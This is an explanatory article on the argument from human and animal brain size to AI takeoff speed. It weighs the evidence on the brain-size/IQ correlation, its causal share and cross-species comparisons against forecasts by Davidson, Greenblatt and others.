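# Brain size, general intelligence and AI takeoff speed

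## What is the argument from brain size to takeoff speed?

AI takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. People would have plenty of time to react to early signs of danger in a thirty-year takeoff, but little in one that lasted a few months. Forecasters have no completed takeoff to measure, so they look for indirect evidence, and some look at human brains.

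The argument starts from the finding that people with larger brains score slightly higher, on average, on intelligence tests. It assumes that larger brains cause the higher scores by performing more computation. If so, forecasters can use the human data to work out how much more computation an AI would need to go from the abilities of a weak worker to those of a very strong one. If it needs only a modest multiple, and developers can increase their computation by that multiple in a few years, then AI will also go from doing some human work to doing all of it in a few years.

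Tom Davidson (2023), in his *Takeoff speeds report*, worked this argument through for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It needs five claims to hold:

1. Larger brains make people more intelligent. How far does brain size explain differences in intelligence between people, and what do differences between species, such as humans and chimpanzees, add?
2. Intelligence raises output, including research. A test score is not a discovery, so someone has to show that more able people produce more research, and how much more.
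3. Brain size stands for computation. Turning the correlation into a gap in computing power takes a rule for converting a larger brain into a larger AI model and a longer training run.
4. AI gains ability from computation as brains do. AI developers have increased computation enormously, so one can check whether their systems gained ability at the rate that brains suggest.
5. One number is enough to describe ability. Is intelligence one dimension, in people or in AI? If it is not, how long is takeoff when AI abilities are uneven?

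Errors in these claims would not all change the expected takeoff speed in the same direction. If large brains only accompany intelligence, or if AI gains less from computation than brains do, then each increase in computation adds less ability, the gap between weak and strong AI is wider, and takeoff is slower. Steep returns to intelligence have the opposite effect, because if a small edge lets a researcher produce several times as much, a small increase in computation can greatly increase output. Uneven ability also slows takeoff, because AI can do the tasks that suit it long before it can do the rest. As Davidson points out, someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, but calculators can multiply them. In a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he says that the brain-size evidence ignores this problem by assuming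 a one-dimensional spectrum of intelligence.

The evidence that brain size stands for computation is also incomplete. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* makes the common-sense case that bigger brains raise IQ because they hold more neurons, but it reports no known study of whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. One possible reason is that counting neurons involves dissolving the brain.

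### The terms

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily do all of them. He weights each task by the total amount people earned doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include everything the brain does in a job, such as when a plumber works out what is wrong and decides what to do about it. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority. For his headline figure, there must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who does those tasks now.

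He admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he rejects 5% because a single success such as automated driving could account for it, and 50% because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. Even 20% is a high starting point, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year.

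Davidson's forum post separates capabilities takeoff, which is about what AI could do, from impact takeoff, which is about what AI actually changes, given regulation, caution and slow adoption. The brain-size argument concerns capabilities. Other writers measure takeoff from a different starting point. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence, a period that Davidson treats separately.

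Computation here mostly means training computation, the calculation that produces an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Algorithms improve, so an operation in 2025 achieves more than one did in 2020. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by software efficiency. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth of the operations that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, a 2025 training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

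Numbers like these are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ is one OOM, and two OOMs are a factor of a hundred.

The argument also needs a unit for ability. IQ is a score on intelligence tests, scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD) is 15 points. The SD measures how widely scores spread around the average. Someone with an IQ of 115 is one SD above average and scores higher than about 84% of people. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two SDs above average and scores higher than about 98%.

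The effective compute gap, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, is how many more orders of magnitude of effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. For example, if AI that can do 20% of tasks would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and AI that can do all of them would take 10³⁶, the gap is 6 orders of magnitude.

### From a gap to a number of years

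Once a forecaster has a gap, the rest is division:

years of takeoff = gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs gained per year

Davidson illustrates this with the 6-OOM gap and some round growth rates. Effective compute is the money spent on a training run multiplied by the computation each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. He assumes that spending grows at 30% a year and the other two at 40% each. These are continuous rates, which add when the quantities multiply, so effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 110% a year. After *t* years it has grown by a factor of e^(1.1*t*). Six OOMs are a factor of a million, which it reaches when *t* = ln(1,000,000) ÷ 1.1, or about 12.6 years.

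A continuous growth rate of 110% multiplies effective compute by about 3 each year, which is 0.48 OOMs. If the 110% were compounded only once a year, effective compute would multiply by only 2.1 each year, and the same crossing would take more than 18 years.

Newer estimates of the speed are much higher than the one in this illustration. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that effective compute grows around 15-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs. At that pace, 6 OOMs take five years. Much of the growth comes from hardware and spending. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites a trend from the research institute Epoch in which the compute used in frontier training runs rises 4.5-fold a year, about 0.65 OOMs, not counting better algorithms.

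The speed also changes during the crossing. Developers can raise it by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run, but that share is limited. In the Open Philanthropy summary's simple calculation, which leaves out AI's help with research, the speed starts at about 0.7 OOMs a year and falls to about 0.4 as the share approaches its limit. AI that does part of the research raises the speed again, and Davidson's simulations suggest that this shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The equation therefore needs a forecast of the average speed over the whole crossing.

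People argue about the size of the gap because each additional order of magnitude adds about two years to takeoff at the speed in Davidson's illustration and about ten months at Greenblatt's.

### Why the argument needs a cause

Brain size enters the argument through the gap, where the statistics need some care. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. A slope is how much one quantity changes, on average, when the other changes by a given amount. Neither measures how changing one quantity would affect the other.

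Take the figures that Greenblatt uses. People whose brains are one SD larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher in IQ. One SD of brain size is about 12% of brain volume, and 0.3 SDs of IQ is 4.5 points, so the slope is 4.5 IQ points for a brain 12% larger. (When both quantities are in SDs, the slope and the correlation are the same number, here 0.3.)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1.5 of those 4.5 points arise because the sample includes both young and old people. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers test scores for reasons unrelated to size. Enlarging someone's brain by 12% without changing their age would then add only 3 points. This causal slope is the relevant one for AI, because a developer who makes a model larger doesn't also change anything equivalent to its age.

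Greenblatt himself says ageing might make the correlation overstate the effect of size. Genes might too, because someone with fewer harmful mutations may have a larger brain that also, for separate reasons, works better.

A discrepancy of 1.5 IQ points matters little between two ordinary people, but the argument concerns brains, or models, ten times larger. A tenfold increase is about 20 SDs of brain size, so the 1.5 points become 30, roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top 2 or 3%. No human brain is close to that size, so even a perfectly measured causal slope would have to hold far outside the measured range. Davidson calls this step "extrapolating heroically" in the Open Philanthropy summary.

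### Where the argument comes from

Davidson built his report on Ajeya Cotra's *Bio Anchors*, which used machine-learning trends and comparisons with biological systems to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. He added a second, weaker AI and asked how long it would take to get from that to human-level AI. The brain-size argument was one way to estimate the gap between the two. Davidson says in a footnote that he took the argument largely from a document by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and in his acknowledgements he thanks Carl Shulman for introducing many of the report's core ideas.

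Parts of the reasoning were already public in the 2021 transcript *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. Shulman cites Christiano for a correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability of about 0.3 to 0.4, after correction for measurement error in the ability tests. He adds that removing confounding causes might lower the figure, or that setting aside variation in volume that has no function might raise it a little. He leans towards reading human differences in machine-learning terms, with brain size as model size and experience and motivation as the other ingredients, but grants that the evidence has not "cleanly and conclusively" shown this.

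Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought this style of forecasting too optimistic, asked how independent these opinions were. Cotra joked that Shulman was the source of all opinions at Open Philanthropy. Shulman answered that he had worked on brain evolution long before, and that Christiano had heard his points and arrived at some parts independently. Shulman, Christiano and Davidson all find the brain-size comparison informative, but their agreement should count for less than if each had reached that view separately.

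Greenblatt applies the same correlation to the top of the human range. He asks how much more capable AI becomes with further effective compute once it already matches the best human experts and does AI research by itself. The brain data provide one estimate, in standard deviations (SDs) of human ability per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute.

Neither Davidson nor Greenblatt rests his forecast on the argument from brain size. Davidson lists eight considerations that bear on the gap and weights each from 1 to 5. He gives the correlation between brain size and IQ a 3, the same as the evidence on how AI improves with computation within a single domain. Three considerations get more weight, including the practical difficulty of automating only part of a job. His overall best guess for the gap is about 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 possible. Greenblatt mentions the brain comparison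 in a footnote and says that he doesn't put much weight on it, though it raises his estimate somewhat. For both, the comparison points towards faster progress, because people's brains suggest more ability for each OOM of computation than either author sees in the record of AI systems.

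## How far does brain size explain differences in intelligence between people?

Greenblatt's correlation of 0.3 between brain size and IQ, and the 0.3 to 0.4 that Shulman cites, are at the high end of what researchers now report. Most estimates from brain scans and intelligence tests are closer to 0.24. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so at 0.24 brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Someone who guessed that the larger-brained of two strangers had the higher IQ would be right about 58% of the time.

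Brain size can explain only a small share of the variation in intelligence and still have a large effect, because healthy adult brains are all fairly similar in size. The takeoff argument depends on the size of that effect (the causal slope) rather than the share of variation explained, so it needs a good figure for the correlation and some idea of how much of it is causal.

### How the estimates fell as the samples grew

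Early researchers measured heads from the outside. Such measurements correlate with intelligence at around 0.19, according to a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) described in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) then let researchers measure the brain itself in living people. In 1991 Willerman and colleagues scanned 40 college students and reported a correlation of 0.51. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) instead lists 0.51 as the correlation for the 20 men in that sample and 0.33 for the 20 women. Even if 0.51 is the correlation for all 40 students, a sample that small gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.71, so the much lower estimates that came later are just about compatible with it.

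In 2005, McDaniel pooled 37 samples with 1,530 people and found a correlation of 0.29 between brain size and intelligence, or 0.33 after correcting for samples in which people's abilities were unusually similar. In 2015, Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies of more than 8,000 people, including many unpublished results, and found a correlation of 0.24.

Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, thought this estimate was too low. They took 32 correlations from the same collection, covering 2,305 healthy adults, and got 0.27, or 0.30 after correction. Using only the samples with the best intelligence tests, they got 0.39 and concluded that the true correlation is about 0.40.

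Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, used one large sample instead of pooling small ones. They drew it from the UK Biobank, which had recruited half a million British adults aged 40 to 69 and was scanning some of them. They preregistered the study, publishing their analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. Among 13,608 people, the correlation between brain size and intelligence was 0.19 after controls for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain went with about 2 more IQ points.

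The 2022 meta-analysis is much larger than the earlier ones, with 194 samples and more than 26,000 people. Pietschnig and his co-authors found a correlation of 0.24 for healthy people and 0.23 with patients included. Lee and Morris's 2025 review of what genetics has added to the study of intelligence still takes its figure of about 0.25 from this meta-analysis.

| Study | People | Correlation | After correction |
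|---|---|---|---|
| Willerman, 1991 | 40 | 0.51 | – |
| McDaniel, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.29 | 0.33 (range) |
| Pietschnig's team, 2015 | over 8,000 | 0.24 | – |
| Gignac and Bates | 2,305 | 0.27 | 0.30 (range) |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19 | up to 0.25 (measurement error) |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022 | over 26,000 | 0.23 | 0.26 (range) |

### Why the estimates disagree

Publication bias explains a good part of the fall. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a strong correlation than a weak one, so a meta-analysis that includes only published results overestimates the average. In the 2015 collection, the correlation averaged 0.30 in the 53 published samples and 0.17 in the 67 unpublished ones.

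Gignac and Bates replied with a test called a p-curve. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If researchers had kept reanalysing their data until something became significant, many p-values would lie just under 0.05. Gignac and Bates found that most of the significant p-values were below 0.025, as a real effect would produce. This is good evidence that the correlation isn't zero, but much weaker evidence about its size, because a real correlation of 0.2 would give the same kind of curve if journals printed only the stronger findings.

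Estimates of the correlation have also fallen over time, by about 0.005 per year of publication in the healthy samples that Pietschnig and colleagues analysed, or 0.15 over three decades. Early studies of almost any effect tend to overstate it. However, Pietschnig and colleagues' average may be slightly too low, because they entered zero for 30 of their 454 correlations. They did this when a paper called a result non-significant without giving a number and its authors didn't reply to enquiries.

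#### Noisy tests

A poor test hides part of a real correlation, because luck and inattention move people's scores in ways unrelated to their brains. The main test in the UK Biobank was very short, with 13 questions in two minutes. When people took it more than once, their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Psychologists call this figure the reliability of the test, and they correct for measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by its square root:

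0.19 ÷ √0.60 ≈ 0.25

The corrected figure is the relevant one for the takeoff argument, which concerns ability rather than scores on a two-minute quiz. Another analysis of UK Biobank volunteers, *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, supports that figure. It combined four tests to estimate the general factor, or *g*, which is what scores on different mental tests have in common. Combining the tests removes much of the noise in each one. In 18,426 people, *g* and brain volume had a correlation of 0.276, according to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*.

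Gignac and Bates graded each study's intelligence assessment by the number of tests, the variety of abilities covered and the time taken. An "excellent" assessment has at least nine tests, covers at least three kinds of ability and takes at least 40 minutes. The corrected correlations between brain size and intelligence were 0.21 for studies with fair assessments, 0.32 for good ones and 0.39 for excellent ones. Their figure of 0.40 comes from the excellent group.

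However, the 0.39 comes from 13 samples with 565 people in total, about 43 each. Long tests are more practical in small studies, but small studies produce the most erratic results, so publication bias affects them most. With many more samples, Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.31 for excellent tests and 0.19 for good ones. The samples with good tests were nearly six times as large on average, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better tests and how much from small studies exaggerating the correlation. Fair tests, which should have given the lowest correlation, gave 0.33, though only seven samples used them. Better tests probably do find a stronger link, but this evidence is weak support for a correlation as high as 0.40.

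#### Narrow samples

A sample of students leaves out most people with low IQs. When people in a sample have similar IQs, there is less variation for brain size to predict, so its correlation with IQ shrinks even if the underlying relationship is the same. Psychologists call this range restriction.

The usual correction compares the spread of scores in the sample with the spread in the population. If *r* is the observed correlation and *u* is the population's SD divided by the sample's, then:

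corrected correlation = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.30, but researchers test students whose IQs have an SD of 10 points instead of 15. They would observe a correlation of about 0.205. Here *u* is 1.5, and the formula corrects 0.205 back to 0.30.

Real samples are less narrow than this, and in the meta-analyses the correction adds only 0.03 or 0.04 to the correlation. Researchers can apply it only where they know the spread of scores. McDaniel knew the spread for 16 of his 37 samples, so his 0.33 may be a little low. Nave's team didn't make this correction, although people of higher social and economic status were overrepresented among their volunteers.

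#### Patients and children

Gignac and Bates also object to including people with psychiatric or neurological illnesses, because an illness can lower some patients' scores much more than others' and so obscure any link with brain size. They leave out children because young brains mature at different rates. Both precautions are sensible, but neither makes much difference in the larger collection. Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 in patients and 0.24 in healthy people, a difference that chance could easily produce. The correlation was 0.24 in both healthy adults and healthy children. McDaniel had reported 0.38 for men and 0.22 for boys, but that difference seems to have come from his small samples.

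Meta-analysts must choose whom to include and what to correct, so Pietschnig and colleagues ran the analysis under 432 combinations of choices they considered reasonable. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. Gignac and Bates's 0.40 is above all of these. Allowing for measurement error and some range restriction, 0.25 to 0.30 seems a fair estimate for the population. Greenblatt's 0.3 is at the top of that range, before considering how much of the correlation is causal.

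### What brothers and sisters show

Brain size and intelligence can be correlated among unrelated people even if brain size has no effect on intelligence. Some families have better food and medical care, which might enlarge their children's brains, and also better schools, which raise test scores. Mate choice can also produce a correlation. Lee and Morris give the example of people with high IQs tending to choose tall partners. These couples' children inherit genes for both traits, and after some generations height and IQ become correlated even though neither causes the other. The same could happen with large brains and intelligence.

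Researchers can avoid these problems by comparing siblings, who have the same parents and usually grow up in the same home. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of nearly every gene at random, so a child who receives a gene for a larger brain is no more likely than a sibling to receive an unrelated gene for higher IQ from elsewhere in the genome. If the correlation between brain size and IQ came only from money, schooling or choice of partner, the sibling with the larger brain should be no more likely to have the higher score.

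Early studies seemed to show that brain size and intelligence are not correlated within families. But they all had fewer than 100 people, or at most about 50 sibling pairs. With 50 pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If the true within-family correlation were 0.18, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in four, so we would expect a few studies to miss it even if brain size matters.

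Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with much larger samples in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*. Among 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study that recruited many twins and siblings, the within-family correlation was 0.18 after correction for measurement error. In a Minnesota study of 2,698 twins and other family members, they used head circumference instead of a scan and found a correlation of 0.19.

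These figures are about two-thirds of the 0.25 to 0.30 that the population studies support. We would expect a difference of that size if family background and mating patterns inflated the population figure but didn't produce all of it. The comparison is rough because the people and the tests differ. Chance could also affect it, since a thousand people make only about 500 pairs, and a correlation of 0.18 from that many pairs could easily be 0.09 too high or too low. The larger Minnesota sample makes a big error less likely.

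The figure of 0.18 might also be slightly low. Siblings differ less than strangers do in both brain size and IQ. If both spreads shrink in the same proportion, a brain one SD larger still goes with an IQ 0.18 SDs higher. If siblings' brains are more alike than their IQs, the IQ difference is somewhat larger.

The sibling design can't control for causes that differ within a family. One child may have a difficult birth, a serious illness or more harmful mutations than the other, any of which could both slow brain growth and lower test scores. Intelligence could also affect brain size, since Nave and colleagues point out that brains adapt to the way people use them.

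### What the genetic studies can and cannot rule out

Genetic data help determine the direction of the effect. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers test millions of places in the genome, one at a time, in a large number of people to see whether the variant people carry there is correlated with a trait such as height, brain volume or IQ.

If larger brains cause higher intelligence, a genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ a little. But a variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in some other way, such as by improving the connections between neurons. So nearly all the variants found in studies of brain size should affect IQ in the same direction, while the variants found in studies of IQ should affect brain size much less consistently.

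Lee and Morris describe a test of this by Jansen and colleagues. All 24 of the genetic variants most strongly linked to brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction as brain volume. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 17 million. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ, only 151 (62%) shifted brain volume in the same direction as IQ. That is more than the half expected by chance, which fits with some of them affecting IQ through brain size, but it is far from all.

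Lee and colleagues had looked for the same asymmetry across the whole genome, including variants too weak to stand out individually, using years of education in place of IQ. They estimated a "genetic causality proportion" of 0.72, on a scale where 0 means the two traits share genetic influences evenly and 1 means everything genetic that affects skull volume also affects education. This figure measures how lopsided the genetic overlap is, not what share of the correlation is causal, and it can't be converted into IQ points.

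The asymmetry makes it unlikely that the correlation comes mainly from intelligence enlarging the brain, which the sibling evidence alone can't rule out. If that were the main cause, the variants for IQ would be the ones with consistent effects on brain size. The mating patterns described above can mislead many of the genetic methods, but they can't explain a correlation between siblings.

General bodily health is another rival explanation, since some babies may grow better in every way. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* used genetic variants for infant size as a natural experiment. Infants whose genes predicted larger heads did better on intelligence tests, but there was no evidence of such an effect for birth weight or birth length. The cause therefore seems to be something more specific to the head than overall growth.

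None of this shows that volume itself raises intelligence. A variant that produced more neurons in some important region would make the brain larger and the person more able. It would pass every test above, even though the extra volume was only a by-product. Lee and Morris think that something like this may be the best interpretation, because the 24-out-of-24 pattern weakens when larger studies add more variants for brain size. If volume were the cause, the newly found variants should raise IQ as reliably as the old ones. The larger studies don't rule out some kind of effect. One of them, by Grasby and colleagues, still found evidence that the structure of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, influences intelligence, according to *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence*.

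### Larger brains without higher scores

Men have larger brains than women on average, but not higher average intelligence. In Nave's sample, being male correlated with brain volume at 0.62, which puts the average man about 1.2 SDs above the average woman in brain size. At 0.19 SDs of ability for each SD of brain size, men would outscore women by about 3.5 IQ points, or by nearly 5 at the corrected figure of 0.25. But the sex differences were small on every cognitive test in the study. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* also reports very small or no differences in average intelligence.

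Brain size and intelligence also correlate within each sex. Nave and colleagues found correlations of 0.16 among women and 0.15 among men, both before correction for measurement error. These are lower than the 0.19 for everyone together mainly because brain sizes vary less within one sex, and each extra cubic centimetre went with about the same gain in score. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* reported a significant correlation for women in every group studied, but none for men in two of the groups. Pietschnig and colleagues, with far more samples, found a correlation of 0.26 for healthy people of both sexes.

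Among people of the same sex, those with larger brains tend to score higher, but men do not score higher than women on average despite having larger brains. The likely reason is that male and female brains differ in other ways that make up for the difference in size. Women's cortex is thicker, for example. Volume is therefore not a simple measure of computation, and it is a reasonable guide to intelligence only when comparing brains that are otherwise built in much the same way.

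Some developmental disorders cause the brain to overgrow, yet the people affected often have intellectual disabilities. Nave and colleagues found that even in their general sample, which contained few such people, the link between brain volume and ability became weaker or disappeared at the extremes. Yankowitz and colleagues, in a study listed by Pietschnig and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.38 in 216 healthy people but only 0.05 in 240 patients. The correlation in patients as a whole is not much different from that in healthy people, but it evidently doesn't hold for some conditions.

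These cases suggest that extra volume helps when it comes from the ordinary growth of useful tissue. The kind of tissue matters in healthy people too. When Nave and colleagues separated the parts of the brain, the volume of grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, had a correlation of 0.13 with test scores. The correlation was 0.06 for white matter, which connects the neurons, and 0.05 for fluid.

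Brain volume may be a rough proxy for something else that affects intelligence, which could strengthen or weaken the takeoff argument. If ability depends on the number of neurons in certain regions, and volume measures that number imprecisely, then the correlation with volume understates how strongly ability depends on those neurons, just as a noisy test understates a real correlation. Shulman's suggested upward adjustment rests on this reasoning. But the adjustment supports the takeoff argument only if volume is a proxy for an amount of computation. If it is a proxy for the quality of the wiring or freedom from harmful mutations, then making a model larger is not obviously equivalent to improving either.

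### How much of the correlation is causal

A causal correlation of 0.15 to 0.25 between brain size and intelligence fits the evidence best, with 0.2 as a reasonable middle value. The sibling studies deserve the most weight because they remove the most obvious sources of error, and they give 0.18 and 0.19. The range extends up to 0.25 to allow for sampling error and the chance that siblings' brains are more alike than their IQs, and down to 0.15 because illness, mutations and other differences within families might affect both brain size and IQ scores.

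A figure of 0.3 is defensible only if the highest reasonable population estimate is right and nothing inflates it, but the sibling figures are a third lower. For the figure to be below 0.1, other differences within families would have to produce around half of the sibling correlation, even though the genetic evidence favours an effect of brain size or something close to it.

If the correlation is 0.2, a brain one SD larger adds 3 IQ points, compared with 4.5 at Greenblatt's 0.3. Each increase in size then adds a third less ability, so the same IQ gain takes 50% more orders of magnitude of brain size.

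## What do differences between species add?

Healthy adults' brains are so similar in size that forecasters have to extrapolate far beyond the human data to estimate the effect of a tenfold difference. Comparing species takes less extrapolation because their brains differ much more. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and about a hundred times as many synapses (connections between neurons) as a rat's. The drawback is that species also differ in many other ways, including how their brains work, how long they take to grow up and how much their members learn from one another.

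Chimpanzees seem to be the most striking case. Their brains are about a third the size of ours, yet only humans build computers. If tripling computation was enough to make that difference, a similarly small increase might take AI from doing little useful work to doing nearly all of it.

### From chimpanzees and rats to a compute gap

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* starts with the difference in brain size, then adjusts for better "software", because evolution also improved how brains work. He guesses that software multiplies the human advantage by another 3 over chimpanzees and another 10 over rats. By this estimate, a human brain is effectively 10 times as large as a chimpanzee's and 1,000 times as large as a rat's.

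Davidson converts these figures into training compute in two ways. The first treats the brain as an AI model of the same size and assumes compute-optimal scaling, in which developers grow a model and its training data together. Training compute rises with about the square of model size, so a model 10 times larger needs about 100 times the compute. The second adds up the computation a brain performs while learning. He assumes that chimpanzees and people learn for about the same length of time, and that people's childhoods are about 30 times as long as rats'.

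| | Chimpanzee to human | Rat to human |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 3× | 100× |
| Better software | 3× | 10× |
| Effective brain size | about 10× | 1,000× |
| Longer learning | none | about 30× |
| Gap from model size, squared | 2 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
| Gap from lifetime learning | 1 OOM | 4.5 OOMs |

These are estimates of the effective compute gap only if an AI at the animal's level could do about 20% of cognitive tasks. Nobody has much evidence on whether it could. Davidson says it is "not crazy" that rats could do 20% if they had evolved for it, but he finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible. His best guess from the two animals together is about 3 OOMs, and he thinks 1 OOM is possible. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report accepts that the animal evidence deserves some weight but calls it "very ungrounded", because it relies on guesses about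 what work such brains could do.

The software allowance is also a guess, and it affects the estimate more than the exact difference in brain size does. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, while by the reviewer's figures, humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes. Using either ratio instead of 3 for brain size changes the 2-OOM estimate by less than half an OOM, but raising the software allowance from 3 to 10 adds a whole OOM.

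### Does brain size predict ability across species?

The takeoff argument treats the brain as a computer, so the relevant measure is how much computation the whole brain performs. Researchers who compare species have often instead used the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. They adjust for body size because large animals have large brains, and some of the extra tissue may only run the larger body. By this measure, human brains are about seven times as large as those of other mammals, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*.

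The psychologist Robert Deaner and his colleagues found that total brain size predicted cognitive ability in non-human primates better than EQ did (*Bigger is smarter*, press release, 2007). Gorillas, for example, have a lower EQ than capuchin monkeys but greater cognitive ability. This result helps the takeoff argument, because total brain size is a better guide to total computation than EQ is.

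In an announcement from his university, Grand Valley State, Deaner said that researchers probably still need to make some correction for body size. Otherwise they would have to explain why elephants and whales, whose brains are larger than ours, don't seem to be smarter than we are.

*A farewell to EQ* estimates how large the correction should be by comparing males and females in primate species whose sexes differ greatly in size. Between the sexes, brain size rises with about the 0.27 power of body size, so an animal ten times heavier would need a brain about 1.9 times as large to be equally capable. This correction is smaller than EQ's and fits the results of cognitive tests on primates better.

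Body size makes little difference to the chimpanzee comparison, because chimpanzees and people weigh roughly the same. But people weigh about 200 times as much as rats. If the primate rule held for rats, a person would need a brain about four times as large as a rat's to match the rat. The useful difference in brain size would then be 25-fold instead of 100-fold, and Davidson's 6 orders of magnitude would fall to 4.8.

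Neuron counts also support comparing people with chimpanzees rather than elephants. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the neurons in an African elephant's brain and found that its cortex has only about a third as many as ours, although the whole brain is about three times as heavy. Among primates, the number of neurons rises almost in proportion to brain volume, so volume is a better guide to computation. Lefebvre (2012) cites her work and Deaner's as reasons to think that absolute brain size may matter more than relative size in primates.

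The link between brain size and ability is still loose. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that neither total brain size nor EQ is enough to explain differences between species. *The lemur baseline* compared lemurs with monkeys and apes on the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of tasks about the physical world and dealing with others. Lemurs, which have much smaller brains, did worse on the physical tasks but about as well on the social ones.

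Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, as *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* points out. The effects of brain size are also hard to separate from those of body size, which alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates, according to *Whatever you want*. So the evidence supports the claim that larger primate brains tend to be more capable, but it doesn't show how much ability a threefold increase adds.

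### Do larger brains also learn for longer?

When Davidson squares the difference in brain size, he assumes that larger brains learn from more data, as larger AI models do. The reviewer found some surprisingly good evidence for this in how long the young of different species take to reach one stage of understanding that hidden objects still exist. Cats, with about 250 million neurons in the cortex, take 2 weeks. Great apes, with 7.5 to 9 billion, take 5 months, and people, with 16.3 billion, take 8 months.

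The reviewer describes this as close to a constant 2 weeks per billion neurons, which is about right for apes and people, but cats take 8 weeks. From cats to people, the number of neurons rises about 65-fold and the time only about 17-fold, so time scales with roughly the 0.7 power of neuron number. If the amount of data scales the same way, compute scales with the 1.7 power of brain size instead of the square, and Davidson's 2 and 6 OOMs become 1.7 and 5.1.

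The milestone comes early in life, so it may be a poor guide to how much an animal learns before adulthood. The reviewer also asks what counts as training data for a brain, which Davidson doesn't explain. Even so, the pattern suggests that people learn for longer than chimpanzees, which would raise Davidson's lifetime-learning estimate slightly above one order of magnitude.

The reviewer knows of no similar evidence within a species. People with larger brains don't have longer childhoods, so any extra ability they have doesn't come from extra data. Squaring the size difference is therefore reasonable when comparing species, but much harder to justify for the correlation between brain size and IQ.

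### Why human brains grew

Yudkowsky uses the same history to argue for fast takeoff but puts much less weight on size. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he says that we can learn very little from the fourfold difference in volume between human and chimpanzee brains by itself. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have taken much less time. He concludes that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms.

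The human data support the same conclusion. With the causal correlation of 0.2 from the previous section, a brain 12% larger adds 3 IQ points. A threefold increase is almost ten such steps, so it adds about 29 points. Extrapolating this far is speculative, but it suggests that someone with a chimpanzee-sized brain that otherwise worked like a human one would have an IQ of about 70. People with an IQ of 70 can talk, unlike chimpanzees, so something other than size must explain much of the difference.

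Yudkowsky's best argument is about how brain size changed as the brain's algorithms improved. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, or if extra neurons would add little thinking, natural selection should then favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew about fourfold. Better algorithms must have made each extra unit of brain more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

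For AI, this would mean that computation and algorithms multiply each other's value. An extra OOM of computation might add much more ability to a better algorithm than to a poor one. The ability slope could then become steeper as AI improves, and a forecaster who measured it on weak systems would underestimate takeoff speed.

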